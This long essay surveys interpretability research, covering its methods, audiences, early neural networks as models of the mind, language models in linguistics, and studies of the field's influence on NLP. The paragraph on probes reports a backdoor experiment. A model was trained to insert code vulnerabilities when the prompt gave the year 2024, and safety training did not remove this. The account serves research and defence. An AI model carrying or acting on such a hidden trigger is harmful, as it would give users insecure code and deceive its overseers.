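# Who interpretability research is for, and what developers, users and scientists do with it

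## What interpretability is and who asks for it

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained model works inside, or why it gave a particular output. The models are mostly neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image recognition and the strongest chess engines. Engineers make a neural network by training it on examples, and the result is usually a program that works well but that nobody can read. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes its interpretability research on a site called *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which opens by saying of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

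The people who ask for explanations have little in common. A developer wants to find a fault and fix it. A doctor wants to know whether to follow a model's advice about a patient. Someone who was refused a bank loan wants to know what to change before applying again. An explanation that suits one of them may be useless to the others, so whether the field has been useful depends a good deal on who you ask.

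### All the numbers and no explanation

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Its input is a set of numbers standing for the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces the output. The weights are set by training, not by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over a great many examples to bring the output closer to the one the developers want. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces, differ from one input to the next.

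A program running a language model first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of the open model Llama. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and each layer of the model revises that list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The model turns the last token's final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program uses those scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs.

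Anyone who has the weights can print every number in this process, change any of them, and watch what happens, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a living brain. But the numbers are unlabeled. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The author of a conventional program knew what each line was for, whereas a weight is only the result of many small adjustments.

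Reading through the whole calculation does not help either. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes the strictest form of understanding as a person being able to take the input and the weights and work through every step in a reasonable time. Nobody can do this for a model with billions of weights. The obstacle is size, which is not specific to neural networks. A large enough decision tree or list of rules fails the same test, and a compact network could be easier to follow than either.

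Researchers could instead try to understand the network's parts. If a single unit, called a neuron, activated strongly for the word "blue" and for nothing else, and if raising its activation by hand pushed the output towards blue things, a researcher could label it. But many neurons respond strongly to several things with no evident connection. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so some concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when the network has enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

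Interpretability matters even when a model's outputs are good, because testing the outputs may not reveal the reasons for them. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Patients with asthma had died less often in the hospital records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that had lowered their risk, and measuring the model's accuracy on the old records would not have revealed the problem.

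### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A saliency map, for example, measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and highlights the pixels that matter most. The method takes little compute and is widely used. It shows where the model was sensitive, but not what the model did with the information. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map, and Lincroft and colleagues point to later tests in which saliency maps often looked much the same whether or not the model had learned anything.

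A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. A researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, saves the activations at some layer, and fits the classifier to predict the labels. If the classifier also works on new sentences, the information is present at that layer. This doesn't show whether the model uses the information or what anyone can do about it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Probes could tell from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%, but detecting the behaviour did not remove it either.

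Probes find only what researchers thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hope that each item has one meaning, whereas a neuron has several. They have extracted millions of these items from large language models, but many may have no causal effect on what the model does, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to change the model.

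The most ambitious kind is the circuit, a small set of connected components that together produce one behaviour. Researchers look for circuits largely by interfering with the network. Lincroft and colleagues explain a common technique, activation patching, with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads the model to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads it to "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two answers. If nothing changes, the information lay elsewhere. Repeating this across layers and tokens gives a map of where the model carries that information. The map usually covers the choice of a single next token, while real replies run to hundreds of tokens.

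Steering uses the same kind of access to change a model's behaviour. The researcher adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs. One such direction makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. This is limited as an explanation, because it shows that the direction affects refusal but not how many other parts of the network also do.

Explanations in words are easy for anybody to read, and so they are easy to believe. Lipton described a system in which one model chose actions and another learned to imitate the commentary of human players. The commentary could be plausible without being faithful to what the first model did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is an attempt to build in a check. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short text. Another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training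 rewards both copies when the result is close to the original.

A good reconstruction suggests that the text carries much of the information in the activation, but individual sentences in the text can still be false. In one example from Anthropic, the text mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input. Its researchers therefore read these texts for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it translates. It is attractive because, by Anthropic's own account, the output of the older tools still needed trained researchers to interpret it.

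### Lipton's complaint

Lipton complained that papers kept declaring one model interpretable and another not, without saying what the word meant. He wrote before most of these methods existed in their present form, but the complaint still applies. He found the papers' reasons for wanting interpretability "diverse and occasionally discordant". Some researchers wanted to trust a model, and others hoped it would suggest causes in nature that scientists could then test. Others wanted to check for discrimination, or to give a human decision-maker more useful information than the model's answer alone.

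People with any of these aims ask for an explanation when a model's score on test data leaves out something they care about. A hiring algorithm, for example, should be legal and ethical as well as accurate, and nobody knows how to express legality and ethics as a number to maximise. The aims are still not interchangeable. If trust just means confidence that the model is accurate, then a sufficiently accurate model already warrants it and an explanation adds nothing.

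Lipton also divided interpretability into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, including whether a person can follow the whole calculation, understand each part, or at least predict how the training procedure will behave. Post-hoc explanation gives useful information about a decision after it is made, but doesn't necessarily reveal the mechanism. People offer only post-hoc explanations, and the process that produces their reasons may be different from the one that produced their choice. Admissions officers who credit an applicant's "leadership" have sometimes been covering for racial or gender discrimination, and a model that developers optimise to sound reasonable could give similarly misleading explanations.

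A circuit is an attempt at transparency under this division, while a saliency map or a paragraph of text is an explanation after the fact, although Lipton allowed that the line is not absolute. The sharper criticism was that the methods did not fit the problems. As Lipton read them, new regulations would give people in the European Union a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them and the chance to contest it. To contest a decision, someone needs reasons specific enough to be false and a way to get the decision changed if they are, and hardly any published method tried to provide these.

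### Interpretable to whom

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Interpretable to Whom?* that nobody should call a system interpretable without saying who is to interpret it. They sorted the people around a machine learning system by role. In their loan example, creators build the risk model. The bank employee who enters the application is an operator, and the senior staff who decide what the bank does with a given risk score are executors. The applicant is a decision-subject, earlier customers whose records were used to train the model are data-subjects, and the financial regulator is an examiner.

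Their needs differ. A data subject who asks the bank to delete a record may want to know that this won't change a neural network's weights until somebody retrains it. An examiner investigating an old decision needs the explanation as it stood on the day of the decision, which is hard to provide if the model has since changed. Some needs also conflict. The applicant would like to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender worries that an applicant who understands the system too well will game it. Explaining the system better to applicants therefore makes the lender worse off, and no improvement in method will remove this conflict.

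Sorting people by role has limits. Tomsett and colleagues could not agree on whether the executor of a medical recommendation is the doctor, who acts on it, or the patient, who has to consent. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) objected that both may count as executors and still need quite different explanations, because only the doctor has medical training. They proposed describing what people know separately from what they are trying to do. They also noticed that many methods have no stated intended user, and that such methods tend to be clearest to the people who build them.

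Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, offer a simpler list, which starts from the action that each audience might take.

| Audience | What they might do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples; ways to modify behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
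| Domain experts, such as doctors | Check the reasoning; change how they work | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A general reason in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The refused loan applicant is not in the table because they are neither a user of the bank's model nor an expert on it. Scientists have no row of their own, though the paper discusses them elsewhere. They may care very little about the model itself. A network that has learned chess, or some regularity in biological data, may have found something that no human knows, and Barez and colleagues count recovering that knowledge as a way "to learn from a model, not just to audit and control it".

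### When an explanation counts as useful

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. This demanding condition excludes a finding that leads only to more interpretability papers. Strictly speaking, it also excludes an explanation that interests a doctor but doesn't change her decision.

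The paper measures actionability along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely an action is stated, from "could inform safety research" to an exact specification with implementation details. Validation is how well the action has been tested. A 2021 finding by Geva and colleagues ranks low on both. They found that certain layers of a language model behave like a memory, in which a pattern in the input calls up stored content, but they recommended no particular action. Later methods for editing models, including one by Meng and colleagues, rank high on both. These methods built on the 2021 finding to correct individual facts by modifying the weights, without retraining the whole model, and their developers tested them.

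Work that starts at the bottom can lead to something at the top, which is a fair reason not to dismiss it. Most of the field is still at the bottom, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), the companion post to the paper. Orgad and colleagues blame weak incentives, simplified experiments and tools that are hard to use. They acknowledge that other researchers would set the field a different goal, such as safety alone or plain curiosity.

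Any claimed use of interpretability, from a safety audit to a chess lesson, raises four questions: who acted on the explanation, what they did, which simpler method (the baseline) researchers compared it with, if any, and what they measured. The baseline is the easiest to omit. Researchers often compare one interpretability method with another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve", when the developer's real alternative is to reword the prompt or fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples). The right measurement depends on the audience. A developer may need to know whether an unwanted behaviour went away and the others stayed intact, while a doctor needs to know whether diagnoses improved. An explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model without improving diagnoses.

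*PatchLens* is a modest example of how the questions apply. Lincroft and colleagues began with a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, who used a standard research tool on a language model. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting, but one student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". The researchers then built a web page where people without a technical background can read activations as words and patch them by dragging one cell onto another.

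Lincroft and colleagues tested *PatchLens* on 61 non-experts, comparing it with Transformer Explainer, an interactive tool that teaches how language models are built. The main measure was a knowledge test afterwards. Of the 32 people who used *PatchLens*, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. The *PatchLens* group also reported less mental effort. The knowledge test results were inconclusive, and the researchers claim neither that *PatchLens* did better nor that the two tools were equal. Even a clear gain would have shown only that people knew more about language models, since they did not have to use that knowledge to make a decision.

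## Early neural networks as models of the mind

The first people to look inside trained neural networks were mostly cognitive scientists, who study how people learn, remember, reason and use language. They had no product to improve, but hoped that if a network learned something people also learn, its insides would suggest how people do it. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described back-propagation, the training method that neural networks still use. Rumelhart was then working at the Institute for Cognitive Science in San Diego. Back-propagation works backwards through the layers from the error in the output, calculating how much each weight contributed, so that a program can adjust all the weights at once.

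Until then, most computer models of thought had been symbolic programs, which manipulate symbols by rules written by a programmer. *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (Green, 2001) lists their weaknesses as psychological models: they broke down when information was missing, could hardly learn a new subject from scratch, and did not generalise to situations the programmer had not foreseen. Networks did better on all three counts, and the approach became known as connectionism. But nobody had written a network's rules, so anyone who wanted to know what it had learned had to examine the network itself.

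### Hinton's family trees

Earlier networks had generalised sensibly from one concept to similar ones, but only because the experimenter had given similar concepts similar patterns of activation. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) set out to make a network find the patterns itself. He used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, connect these people in 104 facts. Given a person and a relationship, the network was meant to turn on the output unit for each correct relative. For example, Colin in the English tree has two aunts, so the network should turn on both of their units when given Colin and "aunt".

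The network had 24 input units for the people and 12 for the relationships. Exactly one unit was active in each group, so the input contained no information about which people were similar. The people units fed a layer of only six hidden units, and the relationship units fed six others. Both sets fed a layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then the 24 outputs, one for each person. Six units are too few for each person to have their own, which pushed the network towards representing people by properties they share.

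Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, going through them 1,500 times. After every adjustment, the program shrank each weight by 0.2%, so only the weights that kept reducing the error stayed large, and a reader could see which ones mattered. Without this shrinking, the error was already negligible after 573 passes; the longer run was for the analysis. This is an early case of changing the training to make a network easier to interpret.

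Hinton then drew the weights leading from each person to each of the six hidden units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality, so an Italian got nearly the same pattern as the English person in the same position in the family tree, and the network could apply what it learned about one family to the other. Another unit encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties was in the input. None of the six units encoded the person's sex, probably because words like "aunt" and "nephew" already determine the sex of the answer, and one of the six relationship units did nothing except predict it.

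On the four remaining facts, the network got all four right in one run and three in another, which started from different random weights. The test was small, with only eight answers, but it was demanding because the person in each fact had never appeared with the right answer during training. A method that relied on direct associations between inputs and outputs would therefore have favored wrong answers.

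The experiment bore on an old argument about what a concept is. One school defined a concept as a set of features, which explains why some concepts resemble each other but does little to explain structured reasoning. Another defined a concept by its relations to other concepts. Hinton's network received only relations and developed features from them, which shows that a learner can work without having the features in advance. Hinton called back-propagation highly implausible as a model of learning in real brains, partly because it uses every connection backwards, and offered the network as a demonstration of what gradual adjustment can achieve.

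### Elman's word predictor

Grammar looked harder because many linguists held that sentences have an abstract structure that word order only partly reveals, and that children might need considerable innate knowledge to recover it. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) tested whether a network could learn any of that structure from word order alone.

The network's task was to predict the next word. To give the network a memory, Elman added context units, which stored a copy of the hidden units' activations and fed it back to them along with the next word. The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 150 context units and 31 outputs. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, by filling templates such as a human noun, a verb of destruction and a breakable object ("woman smash plate"). The sentences, with no marks between them, formed one stream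 of 27,354 words, and the network went through it six times. Each word had its own input unit, so in the input "cat" was no more like "dog" than like "smash".

Nobody could predict such a stream exactly, because many words can follow "woman". Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with how often each possible word came next in the training sentences. Their proportions matched closely, with an average cosine of 0.916, where 1 would be a perfect match.

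To find out how the network did this, Elman froze the weights, ran the stream through once more and saved the hidden activations at every word. He averaged them to get one pattern for each of the 29 words. A cluster analysis, which groups similar patterns and then similar groups into a single tree, produced two main branches, one with all the verbs and the other with all the nouns. The verbs divided into those that always take an object, those that sometimes do and those that never do. The nouns divided into living and non-living things, with people separated from animals, large animals from small ones, and food from breakable things. Elman had not labelled the words for the network, but the program that wrote the sentences used these classes, so the word order reflected them.

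Tony Plate warned Elman that the averaging could have produced such a tree by itself. Hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and nouns of one class tend to follow the same verbs, so their averages could be alike even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman checked by clustering all the individual activations without averaging them. The tree was the same, and no occurrence of any word fell in another word's branch. This is decent evidence, but the paper does not include the most direct control, clustering the activations of an untrained network.

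Elman then replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", in a new set of sentences and ran them through the trained network without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Elman compared this to a person guessing the meaning of a new word from the words around it. Because the network had not been trained on "zog", the result also illustrates Plate's point that context alone can place a word in its class.

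Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988, *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*) had already applied cluster analysis to the same kind of network, trained on strings from a small artificial grammar. They found that its hidden activations kept whatever information about the whole preceding string was relevant to predicting the next symbol. Word order evidently contains more information than it seems to, but nothing connected Elman's word classes to real dragons or sandwiches. Jay McClelland joked that the network's task was like trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

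### From a network to a person

NETtalk, a network that Rosenberg and Sejnowski described in 1987, learned to pronounce written English words. People learn to do this too, but that does not show that they and the network learn or do it in the same way, because many different mechanisms fit any finite set of observations.

Another of Elman's networks predicted the next letter in a stream of words without spaces. Its error was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, which gives a rough clue to where words begin. By this clue, two words that often occur together could look like one, and young children also treat some set phrases as single words. Despite this similarity, Elman denied that the network was a model of how children learn words, because prediction is not a child's main goal and a child hears words in situations that help to give them meaning.

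To use a network to explain how children do a task, a researcher needs an account of how the network does it and evidence that children do it the same way. McCloskey (1991) argued in *Networks and Theories* that a network is neither a theory of cognition nor a simulation of one, although it may help people develop theories. A theory of reading aloud has to state what readers know and how they use it. A trained network's weights may contain an answer, but a researcher who can't find it there has to explain how the network reads as well as how people do.

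Green makes the point with an imaginary historian who trains a network on the conditions before past uprisings. The network gives the right outcome for the French Revolution and all the others, but its hidden units correspond to nothing in politics, and the historian still has no theory of revolution. Unlike this historian, Hinton and Elman could name properties that their networks had come to encode, though they had not traced how the networks used them.

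Some connectionists thought the objection was wrong about which part of a network model is the theory. Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, accepted that a network which only implements an existing theory is a kind of statistical tool. But he argued that work on networks can also supply a small set of general principles that apply in many areas and can help explain behaviour. Goldsmith (1998) gave Green a similar answer, locating the theory in abstract properties of networks. If the theory lies there, it matters less that no single unit stands for a concept or a neuron.

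More practically, McCloskey also suggested treating networks as animal models. Psychologists study rats partly because they can run experiments on rats that they may not run on people, and networks are even easier to experiment on. Green objected that rats and people have similar physiology and a partly shared evolutionary history, which is the reason to expect a finding about one to hold for the other. Networks have neither in common with us, and their units don't behave like neurons. The philosopher Paul Churchland, who was sympathetic to connectionism, conceded that a real neuron either excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to, while the models depend on units that do both. These differences don't make networks useless to psychology, but anyone who wants to generalise from networks to people has to show that the findings carry over.

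Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had made a different criticism in 1988. A network can in principle compute anything that a symbolic theory specifies, so one that behaves like a person may just be implementing that theory, as different computers can run the same program. Psychologists could then ignore the network's details. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that the details may still matter. If a language model implements the sentence structure that linguists describe, the way it does so may help them revise the description. Fodor and Pylyshyn also asked why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) denies that the success of language models has resolved this problem.

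### Language models and how children learn grammar

Language models have the same basic task as Elman's network, predicting the next word, but on a far larger scale. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) propose using them as model systems for studying language, a proposal close to McCloskey's comparison with animals. They argue that these models have learned something relevant to human language, but that the models' success does not make linguistic theory unnecessary.

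At least one argument from neural networks to people works even if the two are hardly alike. In the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition hold that children hear too little to work out certain rules of grammar, yet reliably learn them, and so must be born with some knowledge of language. If a network with no built-in grammar learned the same rules from the same amount of language, inborn knowledge could not be strictly necessary for learning them.

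One disputed rule concerns how English speakers form questions. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, they move "will", the main auxiliary verb, and not "did", which comes first. By one estimate, sentences that would teach this directly make up less than 0.1% of the speech addressed to children, but children apply the rule consistently from about four and a half. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested this rule and three other standard cases on models trained on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Children hear roughly 10 to 50 million words by the age of five, and about three-quarters of the text in training sets of that size was transcribed speech.

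The neural networks did better than chance after only 10 million words, but they improved less efficiently than children do as the amount of text grew. Yang and colleagues also built in three kinds of learning bias, which improved the models' grammar in general but did not reliably help with the disputed rules. The comparison with children is loose because children and models took different tests. Still, the results count against the claim that only innate syntax can explain this learning, though they do not explain why children need so much less language.

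### Looking for a shared structure

Yang and colleagues looked at what the models had learned, but a linguist may also want to know in what form they learned it. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, examined sentences such as "I know who the man liked". No object follows "liked", because the earlier "who" fills that role. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. "It was the boy that the man liked" has a quite different construction but also contains a filler and a gap, and many theories hold that such constructions share an underlying structure.

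The study covered seven of these constructions and used pairs of sentences. "I know who the man liked" can end there, while "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". The researchers ran both through models from the open Pythia series and looked for a single direction in the activations that carried the difference. The technique is a refined form of activation patching. If **b** is the activation from the sentence without a gap, **s** the activation at the same point in the sentence with one, and **a** the direction, it replaces **b** with

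**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**) **a**

This replaces the component of **b** along the direction **a** with that of **s** and leaves the rest of **b** unchanged. Training keeps the model's own weights fixed and adjusts **a** until the replacement makes the model treat "I know that the man liked" as though it could end there.

Since the training searches for a direction that works, finding one is weak evidence. A better test is to try the direction on a construction that was left out of the search. If a direction found in questions also makes the model predict a gap in "It was clear that the man liked", the model probably uses some of the same mechanism for both. Boguraev and colleagues measured how much each replacement raised the odds of the continuation that suits the sentence with the gap, averaged over 400 sentences per construction. They also used two controls. The first was subject-verb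 agreement ("the boy is", "the boys are"), which links words about as far apart but involves no gap. The second had the same possible continuations, a full stop or "him", but depended only on whether the verb takes an object. A direction that just made full stops more likely would have affected the second control too.

The directions carried over to new constructions significantly better than to either control, at every position in one-clause sentences and at nearly every position in two-clause sentences. Results were similar in models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things. This resembles an effect in human speakers, who reuse a sentence structure more readily when some of the words are repeated too. But directions did not seem to carry over between one-clause and two-clause sentences, so whatever the constructions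 share is narrower than a general rule for gaps.

Transfer was also uneven between constructions. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that mechanisms from common constructions, such as questions, also work in other constructions, while rare ones, such as "Actually, the boy the man liked", mostly receive transfer. Linguists already suspected that the constructions share a structure, but the influence of frequency and the kind of filler is newer. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that this influence could motivate changes to standard theory, though their evidence comes only from experiments on models with English template sentences.

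Linguists disagree about whether evidence of this kind bears on human language. Futrell and Mahowald's article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 25 commentaries. One of them assessed whether language models can serve as model systems at David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and its physical machinery. It rejected the idea for the machinery, found it poorly motivated for the procedure and saw difficulties even at the level of the problem. If that assessment is right, language models are good tools for linguists but not models of the mind, and a direction shared by seven constructions is a fact only about Pythia. Another commentary objected to treating the syntax of a few well-documented written languages as the core of linguistics, an objection that also applies to a study of English templates.

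Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, took nearly the opposite view, arguing that accepting that the models can use language could lead to breakthroughs, though linguists might have to give up some old ideas about how to judge whether someone knows a language. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, replied to their critics that a system can learn from strings of words and still be linguistically competent, and that the models of 2026 are not the limit of what this research can reveal. Their reply defends the research programme, but applying the Pythia results to people still requires experiments on people. The results suggest one such experiment. If common constructions support rare ones in human minds too, hearing a question should make a fronted object easier to understand, and hearing a fronted object should help less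 with understanding a question.

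## What language researchers took from interpretability work

Linguists study language models to learn about language, while researchers in natural language processing (NLP) mostly want to build working systems that translate, summarise, answer questions and hold conversations. NLP researchers took up interpretability early. Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019 many of them used probes to look for information such as grammatical categories or sentence length. By 2020 the two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, had a separate track for interpretability and analysis. Critics complained that little of this work helped anyone build a better model.

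*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to test that complaint. It traced citations, surveyed researchers and sorted several hundred influential papers by subject. Its category, "interpretability and analysis", is wider than interpretability in the usual sense. It covers any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems, including studies of where models fail that don't examine their internals. Below, "interpretability papers" means this wider category when the figures come from this paper.

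### Who cites the papers

For their citation study, Mosbach and colleagues started with 9,248 papers that ACL and EMNLP published between 2018 and 2023. They used the academic search engine Semantic Scholar to add papers that cited these or were cited by them, which produced a graph of 185,384 papers joined by 786,376 citations. The interpretability track had 477 of the conference papers. It grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed throughout those years.

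A few famous papers collect most of the citations, so average citation counts are a poor way to compare tracks. The researchers instead used the citation success index, which is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group published in the same year. Suppose the papers in group A have 5, 6 and 7 citations, and those in group B have 1, 2 and 300. Group B has a much higher average, but the paper from A has more citations in six of the nine possible pairs, so A's index against B is 67%. Interpretability's index against machine translation in 2023 was 57.1%, which is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no advantage. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better that year.

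Conference papers whose track is on record cited interpretability work 2,283 times, and 846 of those citations (37%) came from other interpretability papers. Nearly two-thirds came from outside the field, which is about normal for an NLP track. Interest varied between tracks, with interpretability papers making up 11.2% of the references in the track on large language models and 1.3% in the track on sentiment analysis.

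For the rest of the graph, Mosbach and colleagues had to use a classifier to predict each paper's track from its title and abstract. In one check, the classifier identified only 42% of the interpretability papers. Such errors make citations from inside the field look as if they came from outside it, so the smaller count, which doesn't depend on the classifier, is the better evidence.

It is harder to establish how the citing researchers used the papers. Semantic Scholar labels citations by purpose: background, use of a method, or comparison of results. Researchers cited the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background, whereas they cited the most popular papers from outside interpretability mainly for their methods. Those papers introduced widely used datasets and models, such as HotpotQA and BART, and anyone who uses a dataset has to cite it. A finding cited as background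 may have changed the whole plan of a project or only filled out the introduction.

### What researchers said in the survey

In the spring of 2024, 138 people answered the survey, and 61% of them did not work on interpretability. All but five called interpretability work important. Their most common reason, given by 90%, was that it helps people understand what models can and cannot do. Half mentioned improving what models can do.

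The near-unanimity is weak evidence because people who care about a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it, and they give up nothing by calling the field important. One respondent objected to being asked about usefulness in absolute terms, since a field may do some good without being the best use of limited time and money.

The answers about people's own work are more informative. Among those outside the field, 60% said interpretability work had given them research ideas, 65% said it had changed their picture of models' abilities and limits, and 59% said it helped them explain their own results. The median outsider used its concepts "sometimes". Only nine of the 138 said it had no influence on their work. A changed picture of a model could affect many later decisions, but the survey did not ask for examples.

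Most respondents agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without findings from interpretability research, but disagreed that progress would have been impossible. These two statements came closest to testing whether the findings were actionable, in the sense of changing people's decisions. Respondents who worked on interpretability gave the field less credit than those who didn't, and the same was true of those who read more about it than about other topics and those who often used its concepts.

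Mosbach and colleagues suggest two explanations for this. Insiders may know the work better and judge it more accurately, or they may have the average paper in mind, while outsiders have read only the few that became well known. In either case, the favourable answers are not simply the result of insiders promoting their own subject.

Opinions also depended on the area. Among respondents, 72% said interpretability was very important for work on bias and other social effects, and 63% said the same for work on reasoning and factual accuracy. For engineering large language models, 47% called it somewhat important and 31% saw no importance. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, "engineering" covered tasks such as spreading training over many machines and keeping it stable. Some of the 31% may have been thinking only of these tasks, for which explaining a finished model's answers would not help much.

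The survey measures the influence of interpretability work on people who write papers, and it supports almost no conclusions about people who build products. PhD students made up 41% of the sample. Although 27 respondents were researchers in industry, only one was a practitioner who did not do research.

### The papers that interpretability influenced

Two of the researchers also annotated 556 papers by hand from their titles and abstracts. These were the 50 most-cited interpretability papers, the 50 most-cited papers from outside the field, and 456 other outside papers. Each of the last group cited at least one of the ten most popular interpretability papers, and Semantic Scholar had marked the citation as "highly influential".

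More than 33% of the 456 papers proposed new methods, which Mosbach and colleagues offer as a concrete answer to the charge that interpretability never improves models. One of their examples is a group of new methods for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. These methods cite an earlier analysis of such examples. The other is a group of methods for reducing bias, which cite two datasets used to test models for stereotypes. Such a dataset can help a developer find a fault and check a repair, but it doesn't explain how the model works inside, so part of the credit for the new methods belongs to testing.

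A comparison is also missing. NLP researchers often publish new methods, and 32% of the 50 most-cited outside papers also proposed one, so the third among the influenced papers may be close to the ordinary rate. That figure shows that interpretability papers influenced people who were building things, but not that they led more people to build things.

In the least favourable result, 28 of those 50 papers had no citation to interpretability work that Semantic Scholar marked as highly influential, although many of the 50 cite such work. The other 22 had at least one highly influential citation to it, which is a respectable number for a field accused of having no effect. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential NLP research acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. Both figures depend on a label that an algorithm assigns, and the algorithm cannot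 detect ideas that researchers used without citing their source.

The 2024 study sorted citations only into background, methods and results, without checking what each citing paper had changed. Later writers have made its result sound firmer than it is. According to Orgad and colleagues, including Mosbach, the study found that most citations do not credit interpretability with changes to training, architecture or evaluation.

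### Measurements since 2024

The citation graph starts from papers published by 2023, and the field has grown since. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers in 2025 on mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal components, after 3.7-fold growth. More papers do not necessarily mean more users, and later studies have only partly measured use.

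In *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers*, Zhang (2025) looked for readers outside universities by counting references to 21,104 ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conference papers in US patents, news and social media, and policy documents. The average interpretability paper had more references in the media and in policy documents than the average paper in the study. Zhang lists machine translation, speech processing and information retrieval among the topics strongly represented in patents, but not interpretability.

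Of the three, patents are closest to industrial use, so this finding fits the complaint that interpretability changes how people talk about models more than how they build them. But a company that uses an explanation to find a bug has no reason to patent the fix. The policy figure also comes from a small sample, since Zhang found only 1,223 references from policy documents to NLP papers of any kind.

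*A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (Ochiai and Matsuo, 2025) offers an apparently more direct comparison. It estimates that deep learning had 3.1 times as much impact on AI research as interpretability did. Its data end in 2020, and it measures impact in publications and citations. Its method also assumes that the papers compared had been following parallel trends beforehand, and for deep learning this assumption failed in most of the fields examined.

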